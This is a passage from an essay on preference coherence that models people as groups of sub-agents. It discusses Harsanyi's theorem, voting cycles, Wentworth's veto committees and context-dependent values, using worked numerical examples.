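For example, suppose a woman has one sub-agent that cares about her work and another that cares about her family. A job abroad is worth 10 to the first and 0 to the second, while staying is worth 4 and 5. If the second sub-agent's weight is k times the first's, the job abroad scores 10 and staying scores 4 + 5k, so the job scores higher only if k is less than 1.2. She takes the job. A month later, she skips a conference worth 6 and 0 to attend a birthday worth 0 and 4. The birthday scores higher only if k is more than 1.5, so no fixed weight fits both choices.

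Harsanyi's second assumption is that the group already obeys the axioms, so his theorem doesn't show that this woman, or anyone else, is coherent. Under that assumption, the theorem gives the form the group's objective must take, but not a way to choose the weights.

Someone could also reject the second assumption. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a society might prefer to hold a fair lottery for a benefit between two people than to give it to one of them outright. The same could be true within one person. A woman who gives equal weight to painting and music, and has a free month to spend on one of them, might rather toss a coin than deny either any chance. A weighted sum gives the coin toss the same value as painting or music, so her preference for the coin breaks the independence axiom. It is hard to call her confused. But fairness seems more important between people, who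 can resent losing, than between hobbies.

The result is very different if the sub-agents vote. The man with the free evening could have three of them, each with a transitive ranking:

| Sub-agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | home | party | hospital |
| Loyalty | hospital | home | party |
| Pride | party | hospital | home |

Loyalty and pride rank the hospital above home, comfort and pride rank the party above the hospital, and comfort and loyalty rank home above the party. A majority vote among these three values gives the man the cyclic preferences he started with. This is the voting paradox, which Iwanir and colleagues had to rule out as an explanation of their worms' choices. Here it happens within one individual, so a person can be incoherent even if each of their values is consistent.

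Majority voting ignores the strength of each sub-agent's preferences. Weighted sums avoid cycles because they use this information, but they need a common scale for comparing, say, comfort with pride, and it isn't obvious that people have one.

### A committee with vetoes

In the 2019 post *Why Subagents?*, the researcher John Wentworth proposed another way for sub-agents to make decisions. Each has a veto, so the group accepts a change only if it makes at least one of them better off and none of them worse off. Such a group doesn't rank some options against each other, but nobody can use it as a money pump.

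Suppose the woman's work and family sub-agents rate three places to live:

| Place | Work | Family |
|---|---|---|
| City flat | 8 | 2 |
| City flat with a garden | 8 | 3 |
| Village house | 3 | 7 |

She would swap the plain flat for the one with a garden, because her family sub-agent gains and her work sub-agent loses nothing. She wouldn't swap either flat for the village house, because her work sub-agent would veto it. She also wouldn't swap the village house for either flat, because her family sub-agent would veto that.

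She has no preference between the village house and either flat, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were indifferent between the house and the plain flat, adding a garden to the flat should make her prefer the flat to the house, and it doesn't. One utility function couldn't produce these refusals, because it would have to give the house and the flat with the garden the same score, and then she would prefer the house to the plain flat.

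She can't lose money in a cycle of swaps, because each swap raises at least one sub-agent's score and lowers none, so she can never return to where she started. This depends on the veto. If she treated a gap in her preferences as permission to swap, she could exchange the flat with a garden for the village house, then the house for the plain flat, and end up worse off.

Her behavior depends on her history, because she stays wherever she starts, whether that is the city or the village. An observer who expected her to have a single utility function would find this inconsistent. Wentworth thought that groups with vetoes might describe people and other real systems better than a single utility function does.

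Wentworth later had doubts, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and David Lorell argued that such sub-agents have a reason to agree in advance on a deal that fills the gaps. Suppose that tomorrow a coin will decide which of two offers the woman gets. One would raise her work score by 4 and lower her family score by 1, and the other would do the reverse. Whichever offer came, the sub-agent whose score it lowered would veto it, so she would gain nothing. If the sub-agents agree today to accept either offer, each can expect to gain ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5, so both prefer the deal to keeping their vetoes. Afterwards the woman acts as if she gave work and family equal weight, at least for these offers.

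If sub-agents can make many such deals, the group should become more like an agent with a single utility function. But they have to foresee the offers, and the loser has to keep its promise after the coin toss. A woman's concerns for her family and her work can't make a contract with each other, but she could make the deal herself and bind herself to it, as others did with savings accounts and deposits. That takes foresight, and Carlsmith's warning against treating a preference as a small agent with something to gain also applies here. The vetoes may be a good description of someone who never makes these deals, and an ant presumably can't make them.

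### Values that depend on context

If people's values are influences whose weights vary with context, as DragonGod argues in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, there may be no answer to how much someone values a thing in general. For example, a man may care a lot about being polite at work and hardly at all when playing football.

DragonGod quotes another writer's suggestion that utility is like a measuring stick. It is useful when two values have to share resources, because it stops a person from wasting resources that could have served both. Somebody who likes dogs and diamonds may compare their prices carefully when she has £1,000 to spend, but she need not have a single ranking of them that covers every possible situation.

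Veit discusses a related disagreement about whether preferences must be transitive. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preferences to lengths. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third, or we no longer know what measuring length means. Paul Anand suggested comparing preferences to matches between sports teams instead. The top team usually beats the second, but nobody finds it paradoxical that a lower team may have the right players to beat the top one. Anand argued that both comparisons are only metaphors, so Davidson's can't prove that preferences must be transitive. Veit agrees, and thinks economists should assume transitivity where it is useful for their question.

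Sub-goals whose weights depend on context can still serve one overall objective. Under Hamilton's rule, the worker's trade-off also depends on her situation. If the man is always polite at work and blunt on the pitch, one ranking of outcomes could fit both behaviours, provided it treats politeness to a client and politeness to a goalkeeper as different outcomes. DragonGod's view conflicts with a single objective only if the weights change in ways that no such ranking captures, or if the ranking needs so many separate contexts that it just lists what the person did.

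A commenter on the post suggested a more practical standard, in which an agent becomes more coherent as its different influences interfere with one another less. The polite footballer does well by this standard. A woman does badly by it if she agrees to weekend shifts whenever she is at the office and pays a colleague £40 to take them whenever she is at home. Her values vary predictably with context, but she still pays £40 each time to undo what she agreed to at the office.

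The commenter expected agents to remove conflicts like this when they notice them. But agents wouldn't then adopt one utility function for everything, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their present values oppose. DragonGod asked another commenter whether they would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function. A person could refuse without contradicting herself. The woman with the weekend shifts has a good reason to stop paying her colleague, but that is no reason to give up her friends, her love of sailing or anything else the simple function would leave out.
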